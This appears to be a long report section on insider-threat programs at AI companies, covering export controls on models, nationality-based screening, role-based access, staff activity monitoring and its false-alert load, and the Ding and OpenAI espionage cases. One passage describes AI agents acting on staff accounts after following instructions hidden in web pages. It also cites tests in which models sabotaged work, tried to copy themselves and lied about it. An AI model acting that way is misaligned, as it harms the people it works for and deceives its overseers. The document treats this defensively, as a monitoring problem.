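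The letter came after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and officials feared that foreign militaries could use the models to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. The White House adviser David Sacks gave a different account, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), saying that the administration had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Whichever account is right, the company's foreign engineers lost access to models they had helped to build because of a dispute over what outsiders could do with them, not in response to any insider.

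The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the order was legally unusual. Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and for years it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. The regulation names particular countries, but the order applied to foreign persons from every country, so a British engineer needed the same license as a Russian one. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

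Other companies saw that the same thing could happen to them. The State of AI, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that weekend that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depended on hiring the best people from anywhere. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* concluded that a general rule of this kind could make it illegal to develop the most advanced models, because so many foreigners work on them. This slightly overstates the problem, since companies could apply for licenses, but applying separately for each person on a large research team would take months. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to NDTV.

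The government withdrew the controls in two steps. In a June 26 letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations and for "Anthropic's foreign national employees". He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the terms. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, expressly including those on deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

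For the 18 days the letter was in force, Anthropic had a legal requirement to keep foreign persons away from the two models, and the exceptions in discrimination law are meant for such requirements. This did not justify restricting permanent residents, because the usual definition of a foreign person excludes them, and it gave no other company a reason to restrict its own staff.

The episode is a good reason to plan for a similar order. If the invented company's 110 visa holders lost access to its newest model for ten working days, the company would lose up to 1,100 days of work, or about five years of one person's time. It could reduce the loss by working out beforehand who counts as a foreign person, which of them need which models, and what else they could do in the meantime. Managers who hire and promote should not have the list of foreign persons, because they might be tempted to use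 it in those decisions.

### What nationality-based suspicion has produced

The China Initiative is the closest thing to a test of suspicion based on national ties. The Justice Department ran it from November 2018 to February 2022 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft linked to China. The department never published a full list of cases, but MIT Technology Review compiled its own in December 2021 and counted 77 cases with 148 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted or had pleaded guilty by then, though many cases were still open. Only 19 of the 77 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets.

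Many of the other China Initiative cases concerned what academics had disclosed on grant applications. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, in January 2022. When the Justice Department ended the program, Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no bias in its prosecutions. But he accepted that grouping cases under that name had created a harmful impression that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard.

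The program also caught people who were stealing secrets. Juries convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to get jet engine designs from GE Aviation, and Xiaorong You, a chemist who took formulas for drink can coatings from Coca-Cola and another employer. In both cases investigators had evidence of specific acts. The numbers can't show how common spying is among researchers of Chinese descent, because investigators chose whom to investigate.

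The effect on everyone else was large. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. It found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country, yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey, so the percentages may be higher than they would be for the whole group. None of the respondents worked at AI companies.

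Xie and colleagues also used publication records to track where scientists of Chinese descent worked. Departures from the United States rose by about 75% after the China Initiative began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The Initiative can't be the only cause, because departures had already been rising for years, China was offering generous research funding, and the pandemic disrupted many people's plans.

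A later study, *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), addresses some of these problems by comparing ethnically Chinese students with other students between 2016 and 2019, before the pandemic. The Chinese students became 16% less likely to attend a US doctoral program, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay in the country afterwards. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. The paper attributes the change to general tension between the United States and China, including visa policy and political rhetoric as well as prosecutions.

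An AI company that drives researchers away also risks strengthening its rivals. Helen Toner, who leads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee that training secrets frequently move between companies and countries in researchers' heads. She also said that Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative, and that it would be a mistake to attribute China's progress to theft alone (Toner (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The best-known precedent is the case of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who lost his clearance in 1950 over suspected communist ties. The United States let him go to China in 1955, where he led the development of its ballistic missiles.

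### Pressure through relatives and ties to home

There are still serious reasons to pay attention to foreign ties. Some governments pressure people abroad by threatening their families at home, and those people may be entirely loyal to their employers.

The clearest evidence comes from campaigns against dissidents and fugitives. In 2023 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men of taking part in a Chinese government scheme to force a former official living in New Jersey to return to China. Members of the group had flown his elderly father from China to tell him what would happen to the family if he refused. Amnesty International interviewed 32 students from mainland China and Hong Kong in eight countries for a 2024 report, and almost a third said that Chinese officials had harassed their families to stop the students from criticizing the government. The sample is small and Amnesty was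 looking for people with such experiences, but the students' accounts are very similar.

There is far less public evidence that states use relatives to extract company secrets. The Bulwark, an online magazine, says Beijing has coerced tens of thousands of Chinese students, tourists and businesspeople into helping its spies, but does not explain how anyone arrived at that number. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. This gives officials a legal basis for pressure, but does not show how often they apply it. In the Google case, Toner notes that Linwei Ding was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. He had started his own company in China, so ambition is enough to explain his actions. However, victims of family threats have strong reasons to keep quiet, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence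 that the threats are rare.

A rule against employing foreign nationals would have excluded only one of the two former Twitter employees whom the Justice Department charged in 2019 with collecting information on dissidents for Saudi Arabia (Axios' *Former Twitter employees charged with spying on behalf of Saudi Arabia* (2019)). That employee, a Saudi citizen, left the country before he could be arrested. The other was a US citizen, and a jury convicted him in 2022.

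The engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room in September 2026 is also a Saudi citizen. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he had worked there since July 2025 and had no authority to attend meetings in the room. Staff found the recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television. He is charged with intercepting conversations. The government had not said whether he acted alone or for a foreign state, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). The FBI is considering economic espionage charges, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties*.

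OpenAI could have learned more from the engineer's business ties than from his citizenship. Vartabedian (2026), in *OpenAI engineer arrested by FBI for allegedly bugging conference room*, reported that he said he had advised Saudi government agencies on technology, and that a Riyadh investment firm listed him as a venture partner alongside a member of the royal family. On a podcast the month before his arrest, he had also described taking the crown prince's advice to learn at leading technology companies and bring the experience home. Many ambitious emigrants would say something similar, but a current business role alongside a member of a ruling family is a conflict of interest whatever the employee's citizenship. A question to all staff about outside roles would have covered it.

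### Four ways to control access

A company can exclude people by nationality, vet people of some nationalities more closely, restrict everyone's access by role, or move sensitive work to a separate cleared team. The table applies each option to the invented company's 400 sensitive jobs.

| Option | Legal risk | Security gained | Talent lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude by nationality | High, unless a law or contract requires it | Fewer people with certain foreign ties, but no protection against citizens | All 160 foreign nationals, or the 60 from high-risk countries |
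| Extra checks by country | Substantial, because people in the same job get different treatment | May find a worrying contact, but misses citizens who have the same contacts | Few dismissals, but some people leave or never apply |
| Access by role for everyone | Low, if managers apply it evenly | Limits what any one person can take, whatever her motive | Some speed for everyone, few people |
| Separate cleared team | Low for jobs that need a clearance | Government vetting, for the classified work only | Nearly all non-citizens on that work |

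Some members of Congress support exclusion. Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee have proposed restricting access to the US national laboratories for people from adversary countries, citing more than 5,000 visits by Chinese citizens in the 2025 fiscal year (*Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026)). That figure doesn't show how many of the visitors took anything.

The security argument for exclusion has some merit. Suppose each of the 60 employees from high-risk countries has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping a foreign service in a given year, and each of the other 340 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The company would then expect 0.06 cases a year from the 60 and 0.034 from everyone else, so removing the 60 would cut the expected number of cases by almost two-thirds. But in a typical year, none of the 60 would have done anything wrong. A control that made such help two-thirds less likely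 among all 400 employees would achieve about the same reduction without removing anyone.

The tenfold difference in that example is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. Excluding foreign nationals would probably achieve less than the calculation suggests, because a foreign service that lost its easiest recruits would put more effort into recruiting citizens. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who did enormous damage spying for Moscow, were both American citizens with clearances.

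Companies may already be adopting the apparent compromise of extra checks for employees from certain countries. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* cites a June 2024 Financial Times report that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening over fears of Chinese espionage, and that the investment firm Sequoia had encouraged some of its companies to do the same. If a company interviews only its Chinese staff about their relatives, it treats them worse because of where they come from, and Title VII applies to all of them. The checks would also miss a naturalized citizen whose parents live in the same city as her Chinese colleague's parents.

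A company is safer asking everyone in a sensitive job the same questions about foreign contacts. Section 126.18 of ITAR offers a model. It covers foreign companies whose staff include citizens of other countries, and it does not treat nationality alone as a bar. A company can instead screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with government agents or business ties. Just Security recommends adapting this for AI companies. The provision also counts continuing contact with a country's citizens, which would include immigrants' regular calls to family there, so a company should ask about the other person's position and what they want before it draws any conclusion.

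Restricting access by role improves security the most because it doesn't depend on predicting who will steal. The company gives each job only the access the work requires, a principle known as need-to-know. Gekker and colleagues would apply it even to people who have passed their checks. Managers have to grant exceptions evenly, because excusing American researchers from the rules but not foreign ones would in effect restrict access by nationality.

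A company needs a separate cleared team for classified work. If it also moved its most important commercial research into that team, so that only people with government vetting could see it, it would lose its foreign researchers on that work and would have a hard time explaining to a court why a job with no classified content required a clearance.

For most companies, it makes sense to base everyone's access on their role, ask everyone in a sensitive job the same questions about their contacts, get export licenses where the law requires them, and use a cleared team only for classified contracts.

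### A visa holder for a custodian post

Suppose the invented company wants to give one of its 40 custodian posts to the strongest candidate, an engineer who has worked there for three years on an H-1B visa. Her parents and brother live in a high-risk country, and her brother works for a state-owned telephone company.

The company should first have its export lawyers check whether the custodian systems contain technology that requires a license to share with someone from her country. The company had to certify whether a license was required when it sponsored her visa, but that certification covered her current job. If the new post does require a license, she stays in her current job until the government decides, and the company keeps the post open or fills it temporarily. If the government refuses, the company can't appoint her, and it can tell her why.

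If no license is needed, she goes through the same vetting as every other custodian, including the interviews and the questions on foreign contacts. The federal adjudicative guidelines are useful because they do not treat relatives abroad as an automatic bar. They direct officials to consider who the relatives are, what the country's government is like, and how likely the person is to have to choose between them and the United States. They also give weight to deep ties in the United States. The vetting team learns that she calls her parents every week, sends them a little money, and speaks to her brother a few times a year. He repairs network equipment and has never asked about her work.

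None of this would justify rejecting her. The company would have stronger grounds if she had hidden her brother's job, if he worked for the country's security service, or if someone there had already asked her for information. The company can test its decision by asking whether it would reject a US citizen with the same relatives and answers. If it would not, it is rejecting her because of her nationality or origin and should expect to lose in court.

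The remaining risk is that someone will threaten her family later. The design of the job can reduce this risk more than further questions can. If every release of the weights needs a second custodian's approval, she can truthfully tell anyone who pressures her that she cannot hand them over alone, which makes her family less useful as a target. The company can also keep her name and role off public web pages and lend her a blank laptop when she visits her home country. It should offer the same to any custodian who travels there.

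Her visa may make her afraid to tell the company that anyone has approached her. If she loses her job, she normally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country, possibly for the place where her family is under threat. The company should promise in writing that she will not lose her job just for reporting pressure, and that if she has to stop working with the weights for a while, it will keep her employed in work that her visa allows. It could also sponsor her for permanent residency, which would make her less dependent on the company and take her outside the deemed-export rules.

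If she accepts the post, the company reviews her access every year, as it does for the other 39. If her brother took a job at the security ministry, the company might move her to other work, and it should do the same with a custodian from Ohio whose brother-in-law took such a job.

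## Monitoring staff activity in a research organization

Vetting and access limits control who can reach an AI company's weights and code. To see what those people do with their access from day to day, government insider threat programs rely on user activity monitoring. Monitoring works best when work is routine, which research rarely is. It also covers only computer activity, so it misses in-person conversations.

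### From a recorded action to a decision

A 2014 directive from the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for classified networks, requires government agencies to be able to log keystrokes, capture screens, collect the full content of emails and chats, and keep copies of files that users move. A company protecting model weights can start by recording only logins, file access, downloads, uploads, the use of removable drives, and commands run on the systems that store the weights. These records would cover most ways of taking a file without anyone having to read private messages.

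The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) distinguishes user activity monitoring from traditional cybersecurity tools, which tend to focus on information leaving an organization. A data loss prevention tool, for example, might block an email with source code attached. User activity monitoring may record the same attempt, but it can also pick up earlier behavior that the outbound tool would miss, such as an employee spending weeks opening projects unrelated to her job.

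To spot unusual behavior, the software needs a picture of normal behavior. It usually builds one from several weeks of records, comparing each person with her own past and with colleagues in similar jobs. A simple measure is

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*,

where *x* is the amount of data she moved today, *m* is her daily average and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how much her days usually differ. A company might set an alert for any *z* above 3. Real products combine many such measures into one score.

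Fixed rules can also trigger alerts. Copying any part of the weights to a removable drive should trigger an alert even if the person has often done it before. Growth in someone's access is another useful trigger because, as *I'm Sorry Dave* notes, insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them.

An alert is only a reason to look into the activity that triggered it. Suppose an engineer at the invented company downloads 30 code repositories in one night. An analyst in the hub first checks whether she has changed teams, started a new project or gone on a business trip. If she joined another team that morning, the analyst closes the alert within minutes. If nothing explains the downloads, the hub's research member looks at the activity without seeing her name. The analyst should need approval from the legal and privacy members before opening her messages or personnel file.

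The senior official then decides whether to talk to the employee, restrict her access or call the FBI. Security staff can cut off her access immediately if model weights appear to be leaving the company, but someone outside the case should review that decision the next day. The employee's manager should not make either decision, since he may want to protect her or get rid of her.

### Why research looks suspicious

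The formula above works well for an accountant who averages 2 gigabytes a day with a standard deviation of 0.5, since anything over 3.5 gigabytes would trigger an alert. A researcher who averages 200 gigabytes with a standard deviation of 150 would not trigger one until she passed 650. On an average day, she could take another 400 gigabytes unnoticed, which is many times the size of the company's entire training code. Irregular work therefore makes theft harder to detect, as well as causing false alarms.

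Some common signs of an insider threat are weak evidence in a research organization because ordinary work produces them too. Researchers work at odd hours when a training run fails at 2 a.m., and they install unfamiliar tools because the tools are new. When a project ends, a whole team may start opening files it has never used. Comparing people with their colleagues helps when 20 of them do the same job, but a company may have only one person working on a particular method.

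An AI company can avoid some of the difficulty of monitoring staff by watching its sensitive assets more closely than the people who use them. Few people have a good reason to copy a complete set of model weights off the systems that hold them, even if they work unusual hours, so an alert on that action would be rare and worth investigating. Code and research methods are harder to monitor this way because staff routinely read them as part of their work.

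### AI agents on staff accounts

AI agents add a newer problem, because an agent that writes code or runs experiments may use the login of the researcher who started it. Suppose an agent copies a folder of training code to outside storage at 3 a.m. The researcher may have told it to. The agent may also have misread a request to back up her work, followed an instruction that an outsider hid in a web page, or pursued a goal that nobody gave it. If the log contains only the researcher's name, the hub can't tell which of these happened, and she may be blamed for something the agent did without her knowledge.

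Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum aimed at the US government, that organizations should treat AI models in high-stakes settings as potential insiders. Three of the four work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior. The authors point out that models now have authorized access to classified networks, while most official definitions of an insider cover only people. In tests, models have sabotaged work, tried to copy themselves and lied about what they did. The memorandum concedes that behavior in staged tests doesn't show how models will act in ordinary use.

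A company can run the same AI agent through a thousand staged temptations before giving it access, block its actions until a person approves them, and keep a full record of its instructions and commands. It can't do most of this with an employee. Pistillo and colleagues overlook these practical advantages when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people.

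The company needs to distinguish an AI agent's actions from those of the person who started it. Each agent should have its own account, linked to that person and limited to the files its task requires. The company can then build a separate baseline of normal activity for agents, so that an agent's overnight work isn't mistaken for a researcher's. It should also keep the agent's instructions, which help to show whether the researcher asked for a particular action, such as copying files at 3 a.m. Those instructions may include private matters, so analysts should need a reason to open them.

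### How many alerts the company can handle

Suppose the invented company's system wrongly flags 0.5% of the people it monitors each week, and an analyst needs four hours to resolve each alert.

| Who the company monitors | People | False alerts a week | False alerts a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 3,000 | 15 | 780 | 3,120 |
| Sensitivity levels 3 to 5 | 450 | 2.25 | 117 | 468 |
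| Staff who can reach weights or core training code | 400 | 2 | 104 | 416 |
| Custodians of the weight systems | 40 | 0.2 | about 10 | about 42 |

Monitoring everyone would take more than three-quarters of the time of a hub with two full-time analysts, while monitoring only the 400 would take about a tenth. In either case, nearly all the alerts would be false because, as with screening tests for spies, real cases are so rare that most of the people flagged are innocent.

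The burden on staff is also larger than it looks from the 0.5% figure. If the false alerts fell at random, about 23% of employees would get at least one in a year. In practice, they would probably fall repeatedly on the employees with the most irregular work.

Monitoring only the 400 leaves out the 50 people whose jobs are sensitive for other reasons, such as those who edit training data or work in the hub itself. The company should add them, since doing so takes only 52 hours a year. The monitoring would still miss the other 2,550 staff. One of them could borrow a colleague's login, collect secrets from a shared folder that someone forgot to restrict, or send a confidential plan to the wrong address. An executive's assistant with only ordinary system access may know more about next year's strategy than most researchers do.

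The company could cover this larger group more cheaply by keeping basic logs without scoring them, and opening a person's records only when a colleague's report or some other sign gives it a reason to. It would lose the chance to detect problems early but could still reconstruct what happened.

Agents could increase the workload again. If each of the 400 ran three agents with their own accounts, and the system flagged agents as often as people, the company would have eight alerts a week instead of two, which would take 1,664 hours a year to investigate. Analysts could save time by sorting alerts before investigating them. If they could close four-fifths in 15 minutes each and spent four hours on each of the others, the 780 alerts from monitoring all staff would take 780 hours instead of 3,120. But an analyst who closes an alert in 15 minutes will sometimes believe a thief's plausible excuse.

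### What tests of detection methods have found

A false-alert rate of 0.5% a week may be optimistic. *ELICIT* (Maloof and Stephens, 2007) describes a system built to detect people using information outside their duties at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the US government. The system detected 84% of staged malicious behavior and wrongly flagged 23 of 1,548 users (1.5%) a day. MITRE is a research organization, so its staff resemble an AI company's more closely than bank clerks would.

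At that rate, the invented company would have six alerts a day from the 400 alone. Over 250 working days, that is 1,500 alerts and 6,000 hours of work, enough to occupy three full-time analysts. Monitoring all 3,000 staff would take more than 22 analysts. The rate depends on where operators set the threshold, and newer systems may do better. A company should therefore measure its own rate on a small group before buying a system for everyone.

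*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator et al., 2013) describes a larger test, which used records from a real company with about 5,500 computer users and about 5.5 million actions a day. A separate team inserted malicious activity into the data, and the researchers measured how well their methods found it. The best result was a 97.9% chance of ranking a randomly chosen malicious day of one person's activity above an innocent one. At that rate, with 5,500 users, about 115 innocent people a day would, on average, rank above a malicious one.

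The 50 most suspicious person-days in that test included up to 65 times as many malicious days as a random 50 would have. How useful such a list is depends on how common malicious days are. If one person-day in 5,000 were malicious, 65 times that rate would be 1.3%, or an average of 0.65 malicious days in a list of 50.

Many other studies use synthetic data, because companies rarely share staff records and have few confirmed insiders to learn from. The best-known dataset comes from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, which generated the activity of imaginary employees and added a few thefts and acts of sabotage. Tuor and colleagues (2017) tested neural networks on a version with 4,000 users and five malicious insiders. On average, their best model ranked the malicious events as more unusual than 95.5% of activity. An analyst starting at the top of each day's list would have to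 check roughly 180 people to reach a typical malicious event.

Results like these can show which of two methods better detects a known pattern, but they are much less useful for predicting how many false alerts a company will get. Simulated employees change projects only when programmed to, and they don't download a new tool when a rival releases one. The simulated thefts also contain the signs that their designers expected thieves to leave.

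Even the tests on real workforces used staged attacks. AI companies have not published alert rates or detection results for their own programs. *I'm Sorry Dave* describes much of personnel security as based on custom and practice, with only limited evidence to support it, and the same is true of monitoring.

### Linwei Ding

The case of former Google engineer Linwei Ding is the best public test of what monitoring could have caught at an AI developer. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026 after an 11-day trial, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026) reported that he was secretly working for two companies in China. The details below come from his indictment, so the verdict supports the central claims but not necessarily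 every date.

Ding began uploading files in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He copied text from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. This helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because the PDFs no longer looked like the files Google was protecting. He took about 2,000 pages, an average of about six a day, so an alert based on volume would almost certainly have missed him.

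User activity monitoring had a better chance of catching the engineer. He used a company laptop to copy the material, convert it to PDF and upload it, and few engineers need to repeat those steps for a year. But someone would have had to think of looking for that pattern. A system that only measured how unusual each day's activity was might have come to treat the pattern as normal for him.

Other signs were outside the document systems. In November 2023, Ding presented himself as the chief executive of his own start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. The next month, while he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on three days to make it look as though he was at work. Comparing badge records with the location of his logins could have exposed this.

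Google detected an upload by Ding on December 2, 2023. Six days later, he told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google did not suspend his access until December 29, after it learned about the conference. It then searched his network activity history and found the earlier uploads.

Google therefore already had records of the theft when it accepted his explanation. If it had searched a year of logs before that interview, it might have saved three weeks. This is a good reason to keep logs and to require an analyst to search them whenever someone has moved protected files to a personal account.

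### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The OpenAI case is much less favorable to network monitoring. Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an engineer at the company, with one violation of the federal Wiretap Act, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He has not been convicted. According to the Justice Department, OpenAI's staff found a recorder on September 30, 2026, about two days after someone installed it. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes further allegations from an FBI agent's affidavit.

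| Alleged sign | Could a network monitor have shown it? |
|---|---|
| About six weeks earlier, he asked an internal AI agent which rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met | Yes, but someone planning a meeting might ask the same questions |
| Cameras placed him near the conference room on ten days in September | No |
| In late September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to design a recorder | Probably not, unless the person used a company device or network |
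| He put the recorder in a USB port behind the television | Only if it joined the office network or a scan picked up a wireless signal |
| On October 5, a newly installed camera filmed him checking behind the television | No |
| That day, security staff found a second recording board in a bag he had left in a printer room | No |

The questions to the internal agent were on the company's own systems weeks before the recorder appeared. OpenAI had not told Gioino whether they raised an alert. On their own, they probably shouldn't have. If 1% of a company's 3,000 staff asked about meeting rooms in a given week, the hub would have 30 people to look into. The questions become suspicious only when combined with the camera footage and the fact that the person asking had no authority to use the room, and nobody had a reason to connect these until the recorder was found.

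OpenAI said it had no indication that the arrested employee had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). If that is right, an alert on weight files would have had nothing to detect. The company said it used its own models to analyze the device and identify who planted it, so computer records were useful afterwards.

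How much harm the recorder did is also unclear. Gioino reported that nobody could recover or decrypt the files on its memory card, and investigators don't know whether it captured any conversation.

Physical measures would have offered more protection. The company could have searched executive rooms regularly, blocked unused USB ports and put a camera and a badge reader at the door. NCSC counts technology that flags access to sensitive locations as part of an insider threat program, but a company that thinks of monitoring only as software may overlook such technology.

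It is still disputed whether a foreign state was involved. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that in October a magistrate judge ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk, after prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. The same judge granted him $1 million bail on November 24, citing insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

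Alfozan's lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft. Prosecutors replied that the lawyer was wrong to assume their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). They then asked for his return to custody, with a hearing on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. A company shouldn't treat the case as proof of Saudi espionage when deciding whom to monitor.

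### Consent, notice and legal limits

The Wiretap Act, under which Alfozan faces charges, also limits what an employer can record. It bans intercepting other people's calls, conversations and electronic messages, but makes an exception when one party consents. Companies therefore ask staff to sign a monitoring policy, and they repeat the notice on login screens. A separate federal law on stored messages largely lets a company read those on systems it provides. It does not let the company log in to an employee's personal email account, even if she has left the password saved on her work laptop.

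Federal labor law protects most employees who discuss pay or working conditions and bars employers from spying on their attempts to organize. A private company should also copy the government's ban on using insider threat programs against lawful whistleblowers, because a researcher collecting documents for a safety complaint may look much like one collecting them for a rival.

State laws on employee monitoring vary. New York requires employers to give new hires written notice of electronic monitoring and get a signed acknowledgment. Connecticut and Delaware also require notice, though Connecticut makes an exception when an employer reasonably suspects illegal conduct and expects monitoring to produce evidence of it. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording, so a company can't secretly record video meetings there just because its own staff have signed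 a policy.

California's consumer privacy law also covers employees of larger companies. The company must tell employees what data it collects and why, and they can request their data, with exceptions. From January 2027, further rules apply when a company uses software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in decisions such as suspending or dismissing someone. This is another reason to have a person decide what happens after an alert.

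A signed consent form carries much less legal weight in Europe. Regulators there consider employees' consent rarely valid, because people who depend on an employer can't freely refuse. A company usually has to show a legitimate interest in monitoring, choose the least intrusive method that works, and assess the effect on privacy before monitoring starts.

The European Court of Human Rights set out similar tests in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company had dismissed an engineer after reading his messages on an account he had opened for work. The court ruled in his favor because the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether he knew in advance how far the monitoring went, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. That year, Germany's Federal Labor Court ruled that an employer could not use evidence from software that logged a web developer's keystrokes, because the employer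 had no concrete suspicion of a crime or serious breach of duty when it installed the software.

German works councils, which represent employees, can also block monitoring technology until the company negotiates terms. The EU's AI Act bans most software that infers employees' emotions at work, and treats AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behavior as high-risk. If the invented company opened a Berlin office, it could not simply use its California system there. It might log access to weights in both offices but drop screen captures and keystroke records in Berlin, and it would probably lose little by dropping them in California too.

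### Trust and deterrence

Monitoring might prevent theft even if it catches few thieves, because people who expect to be caught may not try. The best field evidence comes from *Cleaning House* (2015), a study by Pierce, Snow and McAfee of 392 restaurants whose owners introduced software that flagged suspicious transactions. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that didn't yet. Theft fell and sales rose, mostly because existing staff changed their behavior.

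However, waiters who pocket cash have little in common with researchers who leak secrets. The restaurant software could recognize a fairly standard set of tricks, and the thefts were frequent enough to measure. A foreign agent has stronger motives and may change methods. Ding's use of Apple Notes fits that pattern, as would Alfozan's alleged use of a relative's chatbot account to help build a recorder. Court cases can't show how many other people monitoring deterred.

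Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 workers and found that electronic monitoring did not improve performance but slightly increased stress. Workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more open and less invasive.

*Stripped of Agency* (Thiel et al., 2021) found that monitoring could encourage rule-breaking. In a survey, monitored employees were more likely than others to admit to misconduct such as taking unapproved breaks or stealing office equipment. This may be because companies monitor their worst-behaved staff, but in an experiment with about 200 people, those told they were under surveillance also cheated more. Thiel and colleagues attribute this to people feeling less responsible for their own conduct, and found that the effect shrank when people felt they were being treated fairly.

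These studies mostly concern performance monitoring, which managers use to check whether someone is working hard enough. Security monitoring may cause less resentment if staff believe it is used only for security. Resentment could do more damage at an AI company, though, because its researchers can easily find other jobs and the program depends on them to report what software can't detect. NCSC considers employees and managers more effective than any monitoring technology at noticing a potential threat, so two extra alerts a week would not make up for losing employees' willingness to come forward.

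The invented company can lower that risk by telling staff exactly which systems it monitors, what it records and who can see the results. It should bar managers from using the data to judge performance, even when they want to know why a project is late. It could also tell staff each quarter how many alerts the hub opened and how many led to an interview. These figures would probably worry people less than rumors would, since there would be 26 false alerts a quarter among the 400, and an analyst could close most of them without speaking to anyone.

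## Getting staff to report concerns, foreign contacts and travel

Monitoring covers company computers, so an insider threat program depends on people to report what happens elsewhere, such as an odd question at a conference or a colleague in trouble. Workers with security clearances must make such reports, and their employers must pass many of them on. An AI company without a clearance has to write its own rules and persuade its staff to follow them.

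### What clearance holders report about themselves

Security Executive Agent Directive 3, in force since June 2017, sets out what people with clearances must tell the government about their own lives. They must report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service, and any continuing relationship with a foreign national that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy. They don't have to report casual public contact with foreign nationals, and they need to report a relationship again only if it changes significantly.

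Private trips abroad need approval in advance. The traveler submits an itinerary, and the agency may give a security briefing. Someone who makes an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico can report it within five business days of returning.

The directive requires people with Top Secret access to report foreign bank accounts, foreign property, direct involvement in a foreign business, and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more. It has no general rule on outside income, but many agencies have separate rules on second jobs. Someone who fails to report can lose their clearance and, with it, their job.

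Thiergart and colleagues adapt part of this system in their draft SL5 standard. At the invented company, the 450 people at levels 3 to 5 would report foreign contacts, and those at the top two levels would also give notice of travel. Notice is a better rule than approval for a private employer, which has little justification for stopping an engineer from visiting her parents.

### Which contacts a researcher should report

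The federal test works when foreign relationships are fairly unusual. An AI researcher may have parents in one country, a former doctoral supervisor in another, and co-authors in three more, and she may see these colleagues at several conferences a year. Her parents would clearly meet the test because of affection, and her supervisor might meet it because of personal obligation.

If each of the 450 people had ten such ties, the hub would receive 4,500 reports in the first year. At 15 minutes each, handling them would take 1,125 hours, more than half of one analyst's working year. Nearly all the reports would describe ordinary ties, and immigrants would have to file most of them.

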